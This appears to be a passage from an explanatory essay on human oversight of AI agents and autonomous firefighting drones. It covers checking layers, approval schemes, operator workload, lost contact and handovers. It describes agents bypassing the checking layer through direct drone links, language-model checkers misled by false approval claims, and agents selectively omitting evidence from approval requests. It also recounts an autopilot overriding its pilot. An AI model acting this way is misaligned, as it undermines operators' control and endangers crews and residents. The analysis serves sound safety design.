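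Another layer of software intercepts each of the agents' actions and can allow it, block it, escalate it to a person, or "sanitize" it, which means changing it to fit the rules. For example, the layer could reduce a requested altitude of 250 feet to 200. That would usually be harmless, but shortening a line of retardant in the same way could leave a gap in a barrier that a crew relies on. The operator should see the change before the drone carries it out.

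The researchers ran the emergency scenario 50 times in a prototype, half of them with faults that made every tool available to every agent. No two of the 25 runs they compared followed the same sequence of actions. This is a good reason to check each action as it happens instead of approving every possible sequence in advance. The agents proposed seven forbidden actions in the runs without faults and 45 in the runs with them, and the software stopped all 52.

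The runs also averaged 4.3 requests for human review, but a script approved every request. The prototype therefore gives no evidence about how well or how quickly a commander would decide. Luo and Leon-Garcia don't present these counts as a security evaluation. The protection works only if every relevant action passes through the checking layer, so an agent with a direct link to a drone could bypass it.

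### Where formal rules fail

Many rules contain open terms, whose meaning depends on the circumstances. Suppose a procedure lets a foam drone act without approval if a person is in "imminent danger". At 4:40 p.m. a resident is still in a back garden, and the fire is forecast to reach the fence at 5:10. Whether the danger is imminent depends on how fast the resident can walk, whether the gate is open and how reliable the forecast is.

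An engineer could define imminent danger as a fire less than ten minutes away. Software can check that number, but the rule would treat a healthy adult with nine minutes to leave as more endangered than a wheelchair user with eleven. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general terms have a core of clear cases surrounded by doubtful ones. Following this pattern, software could treat danger as imminent when the fire is two minutes away and not imminent when it is an hour away. It could ask a person about the cases in between, though this works only if the person has time to answer.

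Missing facts can also change how a rule works in practice. The ban on drops within 150 feet of a person works only if the software has people's locations. Firefighters may carry trackers, but residents usually don't, so a check that uses only trackers misses anyone without one. Thermal cameras help, although hot ground can hide a person. The software should treat an area that no camera has checked recently as unknown, not empty. But if the operator had to answer a question about every small uncertainty, there would be little time for anything else, so the agency has to decide in advance how old a camera scan can be before the drone must check with the operator.

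Checking one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Each camera drone may return to base when its battery is low, but if all three return together, nobody is watching the slope. Luo and Leon-Garcia give an example from data security, in which an agent may read a database, but reading it and then sending a message to an outsider could be a leak. A check for such cases needs a record of earlier actions and a rule about the sequence.

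Some rules are so general that engineers use a language model to interpret them. For example, a model could assess whether a flight path complies with "avoid unnecessary filming of private property." Luo and Leon-Garcia describe such checks as probabilistic, because the model may treat similar cases differently and gives no absolute assurance. They prefer fixed checks for permissions and resource limits, and leave open how to specify rules that need contextual judgment. A model is also vulnerable to misleading text in its input, such as a false report that the commander has already approved an action.

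Language models may be more useful for finding bad rules before an incident. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEED-SET*, argue that general ethical guidelines are too abstract to test a system against directly. Their method separates measurable results, such as fire damage to buildings, from judgments about them, such as which vulnerable groups to rescue first. A language model compares pairs of simulated results on behalf of the people affected, using criteria they supply. The method then looks for more scenarios worth testing. In trials that included fire-rescue drones, it generated up to twice as many of the best test cases as other methods.

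Parashar and colleagues assume that people's criteria stay the same during testing and that the designers already know everything worth measuring. Those assumptions are reasonable when an agency reviews its rules over several weeks, but less so during a fire, when a commander's priorities may change as soon as the last resident has left.

During an incident, a language model's interpretation should be able to make a decision more cautious but not less. If the fixed checks allow a retardant drop but the model finds a possible problem in a radio message, the drone should ask the operator. If the checks refuse a drop because a firefighter is 100 feet away, the model should not be able to override the refusal.

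## Human approval and how many machines one person can supervise

When a drone's checks result in "ask", it sends a request to a person who may be busy with another drone. Agencies can handle these requests in several ways, which differ most in what the drone does if no one answers. The number of machines one person can supervise depends on how often the machines need attention, how long each intervention takes, and whether the person notices problems the machines have not reported.

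### Approval arrangements

| Arrangement | What the person does | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Says yes before every drop, launch or message | The machine does not act |
| Approval of a plan | Says yes once to a set of actions and limits | An unapproved plan does not start, but an approved one keeps running |
| Veto window | Has a fixed time to stop an action the machine has announced | The machine acts |
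| Adjustable autonomy | Answers when the machine is unsure, or when the person has time | The machine acts or does nothing, depending on its settings |

The county's foam drones need approval for each drop and keep their load if the operator doesn't answer. The fire keeps burning in the meantime, so the agency also needs a rule for how long a drone waits before it flies home.

Approving a plan authorizes many actions with one decision. Incident commanders do this when they approve an incident action plan, and the county operator does it by letting the camera drones choose routes inside an agreed area. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues at NASA, reports a test of a control station that groups actions into "plays". A play lists the steps needed to reach a goal, such as bringing a drone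 back to base, and who does each one. The operator can preview a play, as in NAMUR, then change it or execute it for one drone or all of them.

Once the operator approves a plan, the drones carry it out without further input. This is useful while the operator is busy on the radio, but dangerous if the wind has changed since the approval. Approvals should therefore expire at a set time, and some events, such as a crew entering the area, should cancel them early.

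With a veto window, a drone might announce that it will drop foam in 15 seconds and then do so unless the operator stops it. Silence counts as agreement, even though the operator may not have seen the message. A veto window suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a camera drone to the next street, but is poorly suited to a drop near people.

A veto also has to arrive in time and stay in force. In *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) warn that people who supervise drones through a screen often act on stale data and may intervene after the machine has finished. They also describe a crash of one of their own drones. The pilot was flying by hand when a low-battery warning appeared, and switched to hovering flight to land immediately. But the low battery also triggered the autopilot to climb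 for the trip home. The pilot overrode it but then had to land from much higher up, and the motors failed, probably because of the battery. The drone would probably have landed safely if the autopilot had not overridden the pilot's first decision.

### Autonomy that rises and falls

Cleland-Huang and colleagues built Drone Response, a system in which several drones search for people in emergencies. It adjusts how often the drones request help based on their confidence, and its design also accounts for how busy the operator is.

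When a drone's camera picks up something that might be a person, its software calculates two scores. Confidence is the estimated probability that the object is a person. Certainty accounts for noise in the image and for conditions unlike those in the training data. The drone ignores objects with very low confidence. When confidence is somewhat higher but still low, the drone does nothing if certainty is high and refers the sighting to the operator if certainty is low. If the scores are good enough, it can start tracking the person on its own. For a drowning victim, the designers would set the thresholds low so that the drone refers more sightings to the operator and misses fewer people.

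The paper describes two procedures for when a human does not respond. In one, the software records the failure to respond and "responsibility reverts" to the drone. For example, a drone waits its allotted time and then decides to track a possible victim. In the other, the drone acts only if the operator confirms the sighting within a maximum waiting time.

Either response can be sensible, depending on the action. Following someone who turns out not to need help uses some battery and search time, but if the drone ignores a real victim, that person could die. A mistaken foam drop is much harder to correct than following the wrong person, so it makes sense to set the response to silence separately for each kind of action, even on the same drone.

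Drone Response estimates the operator's workload with a points score. In the designers' example, the operator gets:

- 4 points for each drone in the air
- 1, 2 or 3 points for each alert, depending on its importance, with the points shrinking by 30% at each later time step
- 1 point for each unit of time taken to answer a request

An operator with five drones therefore starts at 20 points before any alert arrives. If the score passes a threshold such as 60, the drones could give themselves more autonomy and send notices instead of requests, though the operator could still step in. Cleland-Huang and colleagues have not validated this score in studies with people, and they regard the choice of threshold as an open research problem.

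The workload rule prevents a bottleneck, but it gives the drones the most freedom when the operator is least able to follow them. It can also apply at the wrong time, since an operator who takes a long time to answer may be checking carefully rather than overloaded. An agency could instead have the drones do less when the operator is overloaded. Camera drones would finish the street they were on and hover, and foam drones would stay back from the crews. This would slow the work, but the operator would have less to catch up on afterwards.

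### From five subordinates to six drones

FEMA's guideline of five subordinates per supervisor is a starting point that supervisors may adjust to the work and the people involved. An experienced supervisor could direct more than seven people on routine work in one field, but might want only three on a steep slope at night.

The guideline doesn't transfer directly to drones. A crew leader who meets a locked gate will find another way round and mention it later, whereas a drone may stop and wait. But a drone following a simple route may need nothing from its operator for several minutes.

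Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have estimated the limit for machines with a formula called fan-out:

machines per person = (time a machine can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 100 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds. The formula gives 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6 drones. While the first drone works alone, the operator can attend to the other five for 20 seconds each before the first needs attention again.

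This is optimistic because it assumes that the drones take turns. Real requests bunch together, so three drones may need help within five seconds and then none for two minutes. A more realistic calculation keeps the same averages but lets both times vary randomly, following an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and very long ones are rare. Drones wait in a queue for the one operator.

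Queueing theory has a standard solution for this case, which also describes a mechanic looking after several factory machines. Let W(n) be the average wait in seconds with n drones, and L(n) the average number of drones either waiting or getting attention. Then:

W(n) = 20 × L(n − 1)

L(n) = n × (W(n) + 20) ÷ (W(n) + 120)

The first equation holds because the queue when a drone asks for help is, on average, the one the other n − 1 drones would produce by themselves. A single drone never waits, so L(1) = 20 ÷ 120, or about 0.17. With two drones, the average wait is 20 × 0.17, or about 3 seconds. Repeating the two steps gives the waits for larger teams.

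| Drones | Average wait for attention | Share of time the operator is busy | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 seconds | 47% | 9% |
| 5 | 20 seconds | 72% | 25% |
| 6 | 28 seconds | 81% | 36% |
| 10 | 84 seconds | 98% | 82% |

One operator can still supervise six drones, but each request waits 28 seconds on average before the operator starts to deal with it. A drone that flies on at 10 metres per second covers 280 metres in that time. With five drones and a 30-second veto window, about a quarter of the windows would close before the operator had looked at the message (last column).

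The wait depends heavily on how long each intervention takes. If it takes 30 seconds instead of 20, the average wait with five drones rises from 20 seconds to 44. With 20-second interventions, doubling the time each drone can be left alone to 200 seconds cuts the wait to about 9 seconds. If the town's three camera drones worked under an approved plan and never needed the operator, only the two foam drones would share the queue, and the average wait would be about 3 seconds.

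Even the queueing figures may be too optimistic, because they are based on the assumption that each drone runs into trouble independently. Smoke or a change of wind can affect all of them together. If requests from five drones arrive at once, the last one waits an average of 80 seconds. The operator also has to talk to the drone manager and remember what each drone was doing before giving a sensible answer.

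Software can shorten the wait for the most important requests. Drone Response always displays essential alerts and ranks the rest from 1 to 5, showing them only while the total stays below a maximum. This helps an operator respond sooner to a request from a foam drone near a crew, but low-priority requests wait longer. Operators can also save time by giving several drones a single command, for example to send the whole team home because of smoke.

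### NASA's test with four drones

Both calculations assume that a drone alerts its operator when it has a problem. NASA's experiment shows what can happen when the operator has to notice the problem without an alert.

Dulchinos and colleagues recruited ten certified drone pilots, nine of whom had also flown crewed aircraft. Each supervised four simulated drones mapping a wildfire and the lines bulldozers had cleared to stop it. Every pilot flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without. In some trials, one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the others, a weather change cut visibility for all four drones.

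The assistant displayed a risk score from 0 to 100. When the score reached 50, the assistant recommended a play and selected it on the screen, ready for the pilot to execute. The pilot could type "why" to get the reason. Without the assistant, pilots had the same plays but had to notice the problem and choose a play themselves.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the failing battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
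| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to the first play, failing battery | 77.5 seconds | 43.0 seconds |
| Average time to the first play, poor visibility | 66.8 seconds | 33.5 seconds |

Most of the unassisted pilots never noticed the failing battery, even though they were supervising four drones, fewer than FEMA's five or the formula's six. The average times leave out pilots who did nothing, which makes the unassisted group look better than it was. The averages also rest on few pilots, including only two unassisted pilots in the battery trials.

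The pilots' own ratings showed almost none of this. Situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next, averaged 27.4 without the assistant and 27.3 with it, on a scale that goes up to 46. Ratings of workload and trust didn't differ significantly either. On a separate question, pilots agreed more strongly that the assisted station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. But people can't account for problems they missed when they rate their own awareness. An agency that sets its limit by asking operators whether they feel overloaded could easily set it too high.

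The assistant made the pilots faster, but it also influenced what they chose. Nine of the ten followed its recommendation in both kinds of trial, and the tenth acted before it had made one. Only half the pilots previewed the first play before executing it. Skipping the preview did no harm here, since the scenarios contained no deliberately wrong recommendation. In a real emergency, an operator who skips it approves a plan by name without seeing what the plan will do.

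The experiment was exploratory and its assistant followed a script, so it doesn't show how pilots would work with a language model that writes its own recommendations. Dulchinos and colleagues also suspect their harder trials weren't hard enough to show an effect on workload.

Earlier work on Drone Response found that people struggle to follow several drones at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed recordings of simulated missions to 26 students in a course on drone software. The drones explained on screen what they were doing and why, but 83% of the students could not understand or check all the simultaneous events.

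The researchers then changed the display so that a drone gave a detailed explanation only when its confidence was low. This leaves less to read, but it relies on the drone's confidence being low when it might be wrong. In one recording, a drone misidentified a ball as a person and began to track it. If the drone's confidence in that identification were high, the new display would draw less attention to the mistake.

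Firefighters in a previous study also told the researchers that once they found a victim, they wanted to give that victim all their attention. An operator who focuses on a victim may leave the other drones unattended for several minutes, far longer than the 20 seconds in the calculation.

### Delft and New York

Two other studies concern how much control people keep over autonomous machines, but neither of them tested how many machines a person can supervise.

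*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2024) examines how to measure meaningful human control, which means that people can understand, direct and answer for what a machine does, not just formally approve it. In the arrangement studied, a firefighting robot identifies morally sensitive decisions, leaves those to people and makes the rest itself. Presumably, a person would decide which of two trapped people to reach first, and the robot would choose a route down a corridor.

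The Delft researchers ran a focus group with five experts but did not test the arrangement. The experts thought measuring traceability would be useful. Traceability is roughly whether an outcome can be traced to a person who understood the situation and their own part in it. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose measuring people's responses during and after simulations, and interviewing participants about why things turned out as they did. In the NASA trials, this method would distinguish a pilot who knew why the drones should return from one who pressed the highlighted button, although both produced the same result.

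The more recent study, *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025), used real flights. Two certified pilots flew a delivery drone between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. The study classed the sixteen flights within the pilot's sight as low autonomy and the three beyond it, in which the drone's software did more of the work, as high autonomy.

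On the high-autonomy flights, the drone strayed 71% less from its planned direction and flew about 21% farther per unit of flight time. Observers rated the pilots' situation awareness as highly effective on all three, slightly better than on the other flights, but rated their monitoring of the flight path about 5% lower.

These results are encouraging but weak. The high-autonomy flights followed straight lines in lighter headwinds, while the other flights followed loops, so autonomy may not explain the difference. With so few flights, the researchers estimated they had a 19% to 61% chance of detecting a real difference in the pilots' performance. The weather was good throughout. The pilots also supervised only one drone at a time, so a fire chief can't use the study to decide whether one person should supervise five.

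### San Bernardino County's five-drone team

On October 28, 2026, the San Bernardino County Fire Protection District in California announced a contract for five firefighting drones from Seneca, the company that supplies Aspen. Ryan's *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* (2026) reports that a single pilot will supervise multiple drones, and that the package includes a ground station on a trailer and software to coordinate the flights. Tom's Hardware's *California county deploys autonomous firefighting drones with 500-gallon foam payload* reports that one pilot can supervise all five. The county expects the aircraft in the first half of 2027 and plans to start using them before the peak of that year's fire season, so "deploys" in that headline is premature.

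The fire chief, Dan Munsey, wants to stop 90% of fires before they exceed 10 square feet. Seneca says the team can reach a newly detected fire in five to ten minutes and deliver more than 500 gallons of foam. Ryan notes that the county has published no operational results showing that the drones can meet Munsey's target.

A remote operator supervises Seneca's drones without flying them, according to DroneXL (2026), which covered a July 15 field test by Cal Fire, California's fire agency. The drones are designed to launch themselves when a fire call comes through dispatch, fly to the approximate location, and use infrared and video to find and hit the heat. According to an earlier DroneXL report (2026), a remote pilot can also take manual control, and Seneca demonstrated this in Colorado with an operator in California.

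Other descriptions of Seneca's drones vary. Seneca's *Modernized firefighting infrastructure for the highest fire risk in history* describes launching from a tablet and systems of four to six drones. San Bernardino County called the aircraft semi-autonomous in its release about a December 2025 demonstration. The drone's weight and water capacity are also uncertain, as DroneXL found reports of a 400-pound drone carrying about 20 gallons and of a much lighter one carrying 12.

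The public descriptions leave out whether the operator must approve each drop or can only stop one, how long the operator has, and what a drone does if nobody answers. The automatic launch in Seneca's design suggests a human on the loop for that step, but launching and dropping foam could have different rules. Ryan also reports that the announcement didn't specify which FAA authorisations the county will need to fly several drones at once, or how it will coordinate them with crewed aircraft. Aspen's fire chief was still working out details with federal agencies in February, according to Aspen Public Radio's *AI-powered drones are swooping in to help fight wildfires around Aspen* (2026).

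Speed is a weak argument against having the operator approve the first drop. If approval takes 20 seconds, it adds between 3% and 7% to a response of five to ten minutes. The delay would be far longer if the operator were dealing with four other drones when the request arrived, or if every later drop also needed approval.

How a team of drones attacks a fire affects how many of them one person can supervise. Aspen's fire chief, Jake Andersen, told Aspen Public Radio that one drone could return for water and batteries while the next took over. Flying in relay spreads out the approval requests, so one operator might manage five drones and still check each drop. If all five arrive together at a fire near a house, the operator may have to approve one plan for the whole team. A county buying such a system could ask the maker to demonstrate both approaches, with a firefighter walking into the drop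 area while all five drones are attacking together.

### Whether approval keeps people in charge

Human approval can help because a person often knows something the machine doesn't. For example, the county operator may have just heard on the radio that an engine crew is turning back. Approval also makes it clear who made the decision, although that person may then be blamed for the actions of a machine they barely controlled. Akarma and colleagues' wildfire simulation provides some evidence that approval prevents mistakes, but the reviewers were simulated too.

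The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that human approval is not enough. She writes about military targeting, particularly agents built on language models that combine battlefield data and manage operations. In older systems, programmers fixed when the software had to consult a person, but in newer ones the language model helps decide. Even if someone writes a rule about when to ask, the model has to interpret it.

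The agent's memory can also change how often it asks the operator. In Davidovic's example, an agent recalls that tree shade once made a certain type of vehicle look a different colour. The next time it sees that type of vehicle in shade, it may accept a lower level of confidence or send another sensor to check, without consulting anyone. Two situations that look the same to the operator can lead to different actions, and the operator can't easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

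Davidovic sets a modest minimum standard for human control: a person's judgment must help explain what happened. She compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved the alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of evidence explains the charge. Similarly, a commander who approves a strike based on evidence an agent selected has decided very little.

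She considers three objections:

- People exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. She replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes its plans moves too far from what its designers or commander intended for their judgment to explain the result.
- People can monitor the agent as it works. She replies that it processes too much, too quickly, so they would need another AI system to do the monitoring. They would then be judging whether the systems work properly, which is different from judging the target.
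- A person still makes the final decision. The prosecutor is her reply to this one, because a final decision based on selected evidence mostly reflects the selection.

Davidovic thinks a ban on such agents is unrealistic. She regards human involvement as "window dressing" where people can't exercise real judgment. She recommends relying less on human approval and more on testing, limits that no language model interprets, and rules about how far human judgment may be from the outcome.

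The argument applies to a fire whenever an agent prepares the request for approval. Suppose a language-model agent asks the county operator to approve foam on a burning shed and shows a thermal image with nobody in it. Two minutes earlier, another drone filmed someone walking behind the shed, but the agent judged that sighting too old to mention. The operator's approval is reasonable given the image, but the foam may hit a person.

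One reply is that commanders have always relied on what subordinates choose to report. Davidovic's example involves a human police officer, so the danger of selected evidence is not limited to machines. But a prosecutor can question the officer, who has a duty to disclose relevant evidence and can be punished for hiding it. An agent can also answer questions about its choices, though its explanation may not match what caused them.

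Davidovic also has a larger scale in mind, with hundreds of data sources that no person could review. The county operator has five drones, can open any camera's live picture and can ask a crew leader on the radio who is near the shed. Independent checking is therefore realistic for a few important decisions if the operator has time. It is much less realistic with ten drones, when the operator is busy 98% of the time even in the simple calculation.

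The most useful response is to have ordinary software, rather than the language model, decide when to ask for approval. The software can require approval for every drop within a set distance of a building, whatever the model concludes, and attach every recent sighting of a person near the drop to the request. This is consistent with Davidovic's advice about limits that no language model interprets. Moving the decision to software matters because the agents in Huang and colleagues' tests seldom asked for clarification when their instructions left out a limit.

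Fixed rules don't remove the problem completely, because they depend on what the machine has recognised. If the vision software mistakes a crouching person for a bush, there is no sighting to attach. The Delft arrangement and Drone Response have the same weakness, even without a language model. In the Delft arrangement, the robot selects which decisions are morally sensitive enough to refer to a person. Drone Response doesn't request human input when it is confident but wrong.

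An agency can look for such errors after each incident by having a reviewer watch video from a random sample of occasions when a drone acted without asking, and judge whether it should have asked. During training, instructors could place a person where the drones are likely to miss them, or have the software recommend a bad plan and record how many operators approve it.

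## Lost contact, changes of commander and conflicting orders

Approval works only while a drone can reach the right person. A ridge can block the radio link, a shift change can replace the operator, and a second agency can arrive with its own drones and orders. In each case the drone still has instructions that were authorized when given, but it may have no way to determine whether they still apply.

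### When the link fails

Lost link is the loss of the radio connection between a drone and its control station. According to NWCG, drones approved for American wildfires automatically fly back to their launch and recovery point when they lose link or their battery runs low.

In a flyaway, the drone has no lost-link instructions or isn't following them. NIFC's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Guide UAS Insert* gives the drone crew these steps:

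1. Tell the aerial supervisor, the aircraft in the area and the people on the ground. Give the drone's altitude, direction and remaining battery life.
2. Clear the affected airspace and suspend air operations there.
3. Notify whoever is tracking the flight, the air operations branch director, the incident commander or the dispatch centre, as required.
4. If the drone is heading into controlled airspace, tell the agency that controls it.
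5. Wait until the battery or fuel must have run out.
6. Resume air operations and search for the drone.
7. Report any damage or injury.

When a drone loses contact, the people it could hit hear first, and the helicopter moves away before anyone has to consult the incident commander. The main drawback is that the helicopter misses water drops while it waits. Suppose one of the town's camera drones loses contact at 3:40 p.m. with 12 minutes of battery left. If the helicopter normally drops water every four minutes and stays away until the battery runs out at 3:52, the fire gets three fewer loads.

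The wait could be much longer for a large fixed-wing drone, since some can fly for 14 hours. But contractors' large drones carry transponders, which help radar and other aircraft detect them. The small drones that crews launch from the fire line don't have transponders, so people may have to find them by eye once the link fails.

NIFC lists these steps for flyaways, while NWCG's 2024 standards give nearly the same steps for any loss of control, communication or visual contact. Neither procedure sets a minimum duration, so a strict reading of NWCG's would require the helicopter to leave every time a drone passed behind a ridge for five seconds. Clearing the airspace at once is still safer, because the operator can't tell at first whether the drone is flying home.

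### Return, hold, land or continue

A drone that loses its link usually flies home, but it could also hover in place, land at once or carry on with its task.

| Response | Works well when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | The route and the landing place are clear | An aircraft is working along the route |
| Hold | The link will probably come back soon | The battery is low, or a helicopter needs the space |
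| Land | The ground below is empty | Crews, residents or flames are below |
| Continue | Other pilots already know the route and are avoiding it | Crews have moved, or the task includes a drop |

Height strongly affects the choice. NWCG's table of typical altitudes lists helicopters between the ground and 500 feet. NIFC's *Wildland Fire Unmanned Aircraft Systems Information and Mission Procedures* describes fire-line drones as flying at up to 400 feet, within sight of the pilot, so a small drone's entire route home can be in the helicopters' airspace. Contractors' drones work at 3,500 feet or more. They take off and land inside a reserved cylinder of airspace, marked on incident aviation maps, that runs from the ground to the top of the fire's flight restriction. Returning home is fairly safe for them once they reach the cylinder. Fire-line crews launch from wherever they are working, usually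 without reserved airspace.

Many drones have a safety feature that makes them climb before flying home, so that they clear trees and wires. If one of the town's camera drones loses its link and climbs to 300 feet, it breaks the 200-foot limit and enters the helicopter's path. The climb does no harm if the helicopter has left to refill. Otherwise, it would be better for the drone to finish its current pass and fly home below 200 feet, provided the map of trees and wires is good.

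A foam drone needs a stricter rule. It should never drop its load while out of contact, even if the operator approved the drop a minute earlier, because nobody can call off the drop. It should also avoid carrying a heavy tank over an engine crew on its way home. Before launch, the operator could choose an empty patch of ground where it can land instead.

The drone can't work all this out after the link fails, because its information about crews and aircraft starts to go out of date. A receiver for crewed aircraft's position broadcasts would help it track the helicopter, but not firefighters on foot. The operator therefore has to choose the response in advance, tell the aerial supervisor what it is, and update it whenever the air operations branch changes the airspace. The supervisor can then clear the space the drone is likely to cross.

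An order sent while a drone is out of contact can cause a conflict if it arrives late. Suppose the operator sends "search the north end" at 3:41, gets no reply, and gives that job to another drone. If the link recovers at 3:46 and the original order goes through, both drones will head for the same place. A drone that regains contact should report its position, discard any orders sent during the gap and wait for the operator to confirm its task. While out of contact, it should accept control only from its own station or a backup that the crew named before launch, so that nobody else with a compatible controller can take it over.

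### Handing over to a new commander

A change of commander is more orderly because people plan for it. FEMA's *Transfer of Command Briefing Elements* lists what the outgoing commander should cover, including the situation, objectives, organisation, assignments, resources on the way, communications, and the outlook and concerns. Under FEMA's *Transfer of Command Procedures*, the briefing should take place face to face whenever possible, and everyone at the incident should learn the date and time the change takes effect. The procedure can serve for any change of supervisor, so the drone operator and manager could use it too.

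In practice the handover may be hurried. Fire Engineering's *Transfer of Command* warns that the ideal steps are often impossible. For example, command may transfer because an agency with legal authority over the area arrives after another agency has taken charge, and it may arrive at a busy time.

FEMA's list has no separate entry for approvals that a machine has received but not yet used. This gap is less serious between people. If a supervisor told a crew leader at 5:50 to burn off some grass, and a new supervisor took over at 6:00, the crew leader would probably tell the new supervisor before lighting anything. A drone will report the order only if its software has a rule for handovers.

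A rule for changes of command should distinguish orders from approvals. An order comes from a position in the chain of command, so it can stay in force after the person who gave it leaves. Otherwise all work would stop at every shift change. An approval depends on what one person knew when they gave it. Restrictions can safely carry over, but approvals should lapse unless whoever takes over renews them.

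| What the agent holds | What happens at the handover |
|---|---|
| Current tasks | They continue while the new supervisor confirms, changes or stops each one |
| Limits on what it may do | They stay in force until someone with the authority to change them does so |
| Approvals it has not used | They lapse |
| Requests still waiting for an answer | The software sends them again, with a current picture |
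| Expiry times | The new supervisor sees one beside every task, and sets any that are missing |
| Names of people who may give it orders | The list changes at the announced time |
| Lost-link instructions | The new operator checks the route and landing place |

Whether an approval stays in force also depends on who is leaving. If only the incident commander changes, the drone operator's approvals can stand, because the operator is still watching the drones. Approvals the commander gave personally, such as permission for the planning agent to send residents a message at 7 p.m., should lapse.

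Part of a handover can happen before the new person arrives. NWCG's *Aerial Supervision Transition Checklist* (2025), for supervisors relieving one another above a fire, allows them to go through radio frequencies and the list of aircraft, including drones, in advance. Once on scene, they should cover the chain of command, objectives, priorities and upcoming missions. An incoming drone operator could similarly read the software version and standing limits on the way to the fire, then go through live tasks and approvals in person with the outgoing operator.

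### An approval that outlives its approver

By 5:50 p.m. the residents have left the last street and crews are holding the fire at the back fences. The county operator approves a foam drop on a burning woodpile behind one of the houses. The drone has too little foam left for the drop, so it flies back to refill with the approved drop still in its queue. Suppose this approval has no expiry time, unlike the one at 4:19, which was valid for two minutes.

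At 6:00 a deputy chief takes over as incident commander and a second operator relieves the first. The outgoing operator gives a good briefing on the airspace, the batteries and the position of all five drones, and says that one foam drone is refilling. The new operator reasonably assumes that the drone will request approval before dropping anything.

At 6:10 the operations section chief sends a relief crew from another county to pull the woodpile apart. The drone arrives above it at 6:15 and runs its four checks. The order came from the county's control station, so the authority check passes. The branch's assignment runs until 8 p.m., and the approval is present and hasn't expired. Only the ban on drops within 150 feet of a person could still stop the drop. But the relief crew's trackers don't report to the county's software, and the firefighters are hard to pick out against a hot woodpile.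 If the software wrongly treats the area as empty, it releases the foam.

The first operator had good reason to approve the drop, and the second never approved it. Having approvals expire after a few minutes would have prevented the accident. So would a rule cancelling unused approvals when the operator changes, or a handover screen listing the actions approved for each drone but not yet done.

Cancelling approvals at the handover may cause all the drones to request new ones within the same minute, when the new operator knows least. This is a minor problem with two foam drones, but ten could create the long queues that make large teams so difficult to supervise. The agency could change operators half an hour before or after it changes commanders, or hand over one drone at a time.

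A drone that is out of contact at 6:00 will not receive the cancellation. The simplest protection is to make every approval expire no later than the scheduled end of the approver's shift. The drone then needs only a working clock to detect that the approval has lapsed.

### One plan, several agencies' machines

At 6:40 the northern end of the fire crosses into the national forest, and a Forest Service commander begins sharing command with the town's deputy chief. FEMA allows this transfer from one commander to a unified command. The two commanders agree on one plan, and a single operations section chief directs the work, which formally settles whose orders count.

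The Forest Service also brings a contractor's mapping drone, two drones that drop incendiary spheres, and a planning agent. The new plan includes a burnout, in which crews burn the grass between a road and the fire so that the fire runs out of fuel. At 7:15 the ignition drones start lighting the grass.

A county camera drone detects the new heat. Its software identifies a flare-up close to the town, readies a foam drone and requests the operator's approval. An operator who hasn't been told about the burnout will probably approve. The foam then puts out part of the strip, leaving unburned grass through which the main fire can reach the road. Both drones work as designed, and each operator has one supervisor. The unified plan covers the burnout, but nobody has entered it in the county's software.

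The two planning agents can cause a less obvious conflict. If the town's agent forecasts that the fire will reach the road at 8:00 and the Forest Service's agent forecasts 9:30, the commanders may come to the planning meeting with different deadlines. The planning section should base the plan on one forecast and include the other to show how uncertain the first is.

A drone that arrives without checking in is a more basic problem. NIFC's procedure treats a "non-participating" drone over a fire as an incursion. Crews clear the airspace, suspend flights there, ask for police and wait until the drone leaves or someone stops it. A helicopter crew can't tell another agency's unannounced drone from a hobbyist's by sight. Andy Thurling of the drone company DroneUp warned on a 2025 panel that responders who can't tell authorised drones from others may have to ground aircraft they need (Aerospace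 America, 2025).

### Settling conflicts

The agencies could give one person sole authority to assign tasks to every drone. In this case that would be the air operations branch director, who would see both the burnout and the foam request. This fits ICS best and is the only arrangement here that reliably catches conflicts of purpose. But it is slow if every route change has to go through one busy person, and the director can't help a drone that has lost its link.

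Fixed priorities settle conflicts much faster. NWCG's rule that drones give way to all crewed aircraft, for example, works even when nobody can get through on the radio. Priorities are less dependable when the conflict is about aims. ICS ranks stabilising the incident above preserving property, so a program applying that ranking would put the burnout ahead of foam on a burning shed. That may be right, but not if the shed is about to set fire to a house with a firefighter inside. Without information about the house and the firefighter, the program would still choose the burnout, even though it had applied the ranking correctly.

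Agents could also negotiate, as pilots already do when no aerial supervisor is present. In one of NWCG's sample radio exchanges, a helicopter approaches a division where a drone is flying at or below 2,500 feet. The helicopter pilot offers to stay at 3,500 feet on the way in to drop water, and the drone pilot decides to return and land. Software could agree on height, timing and routes in a fraction of a second, and the agreement would often meet most of both sides' needs.

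Negotiation is a poor way to decide whether to light a strip of grass or put it out, because two programs could agree to foam half of it, which would suit neither plan. Agents should therefore negotiate only within the tasks that people have already assigned. If they can't agree within a few seconds, both should hold at a safe distance and refer the question to the lowest-ranking person who supervises both crews. For the burnout, that is probably the air operations branch director. The request should state the conflict ("the Forest Service lit this fire on purpose"), because a supervisor asked only to approve foam would not learn about it.

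These methods can work together, with one person assigning tasks, fixed priorities preventing collisions, and agents negotiating the remaining details. Engineers have tested this coordination most fully for air traffic at simulated wildfires.

### ACERO

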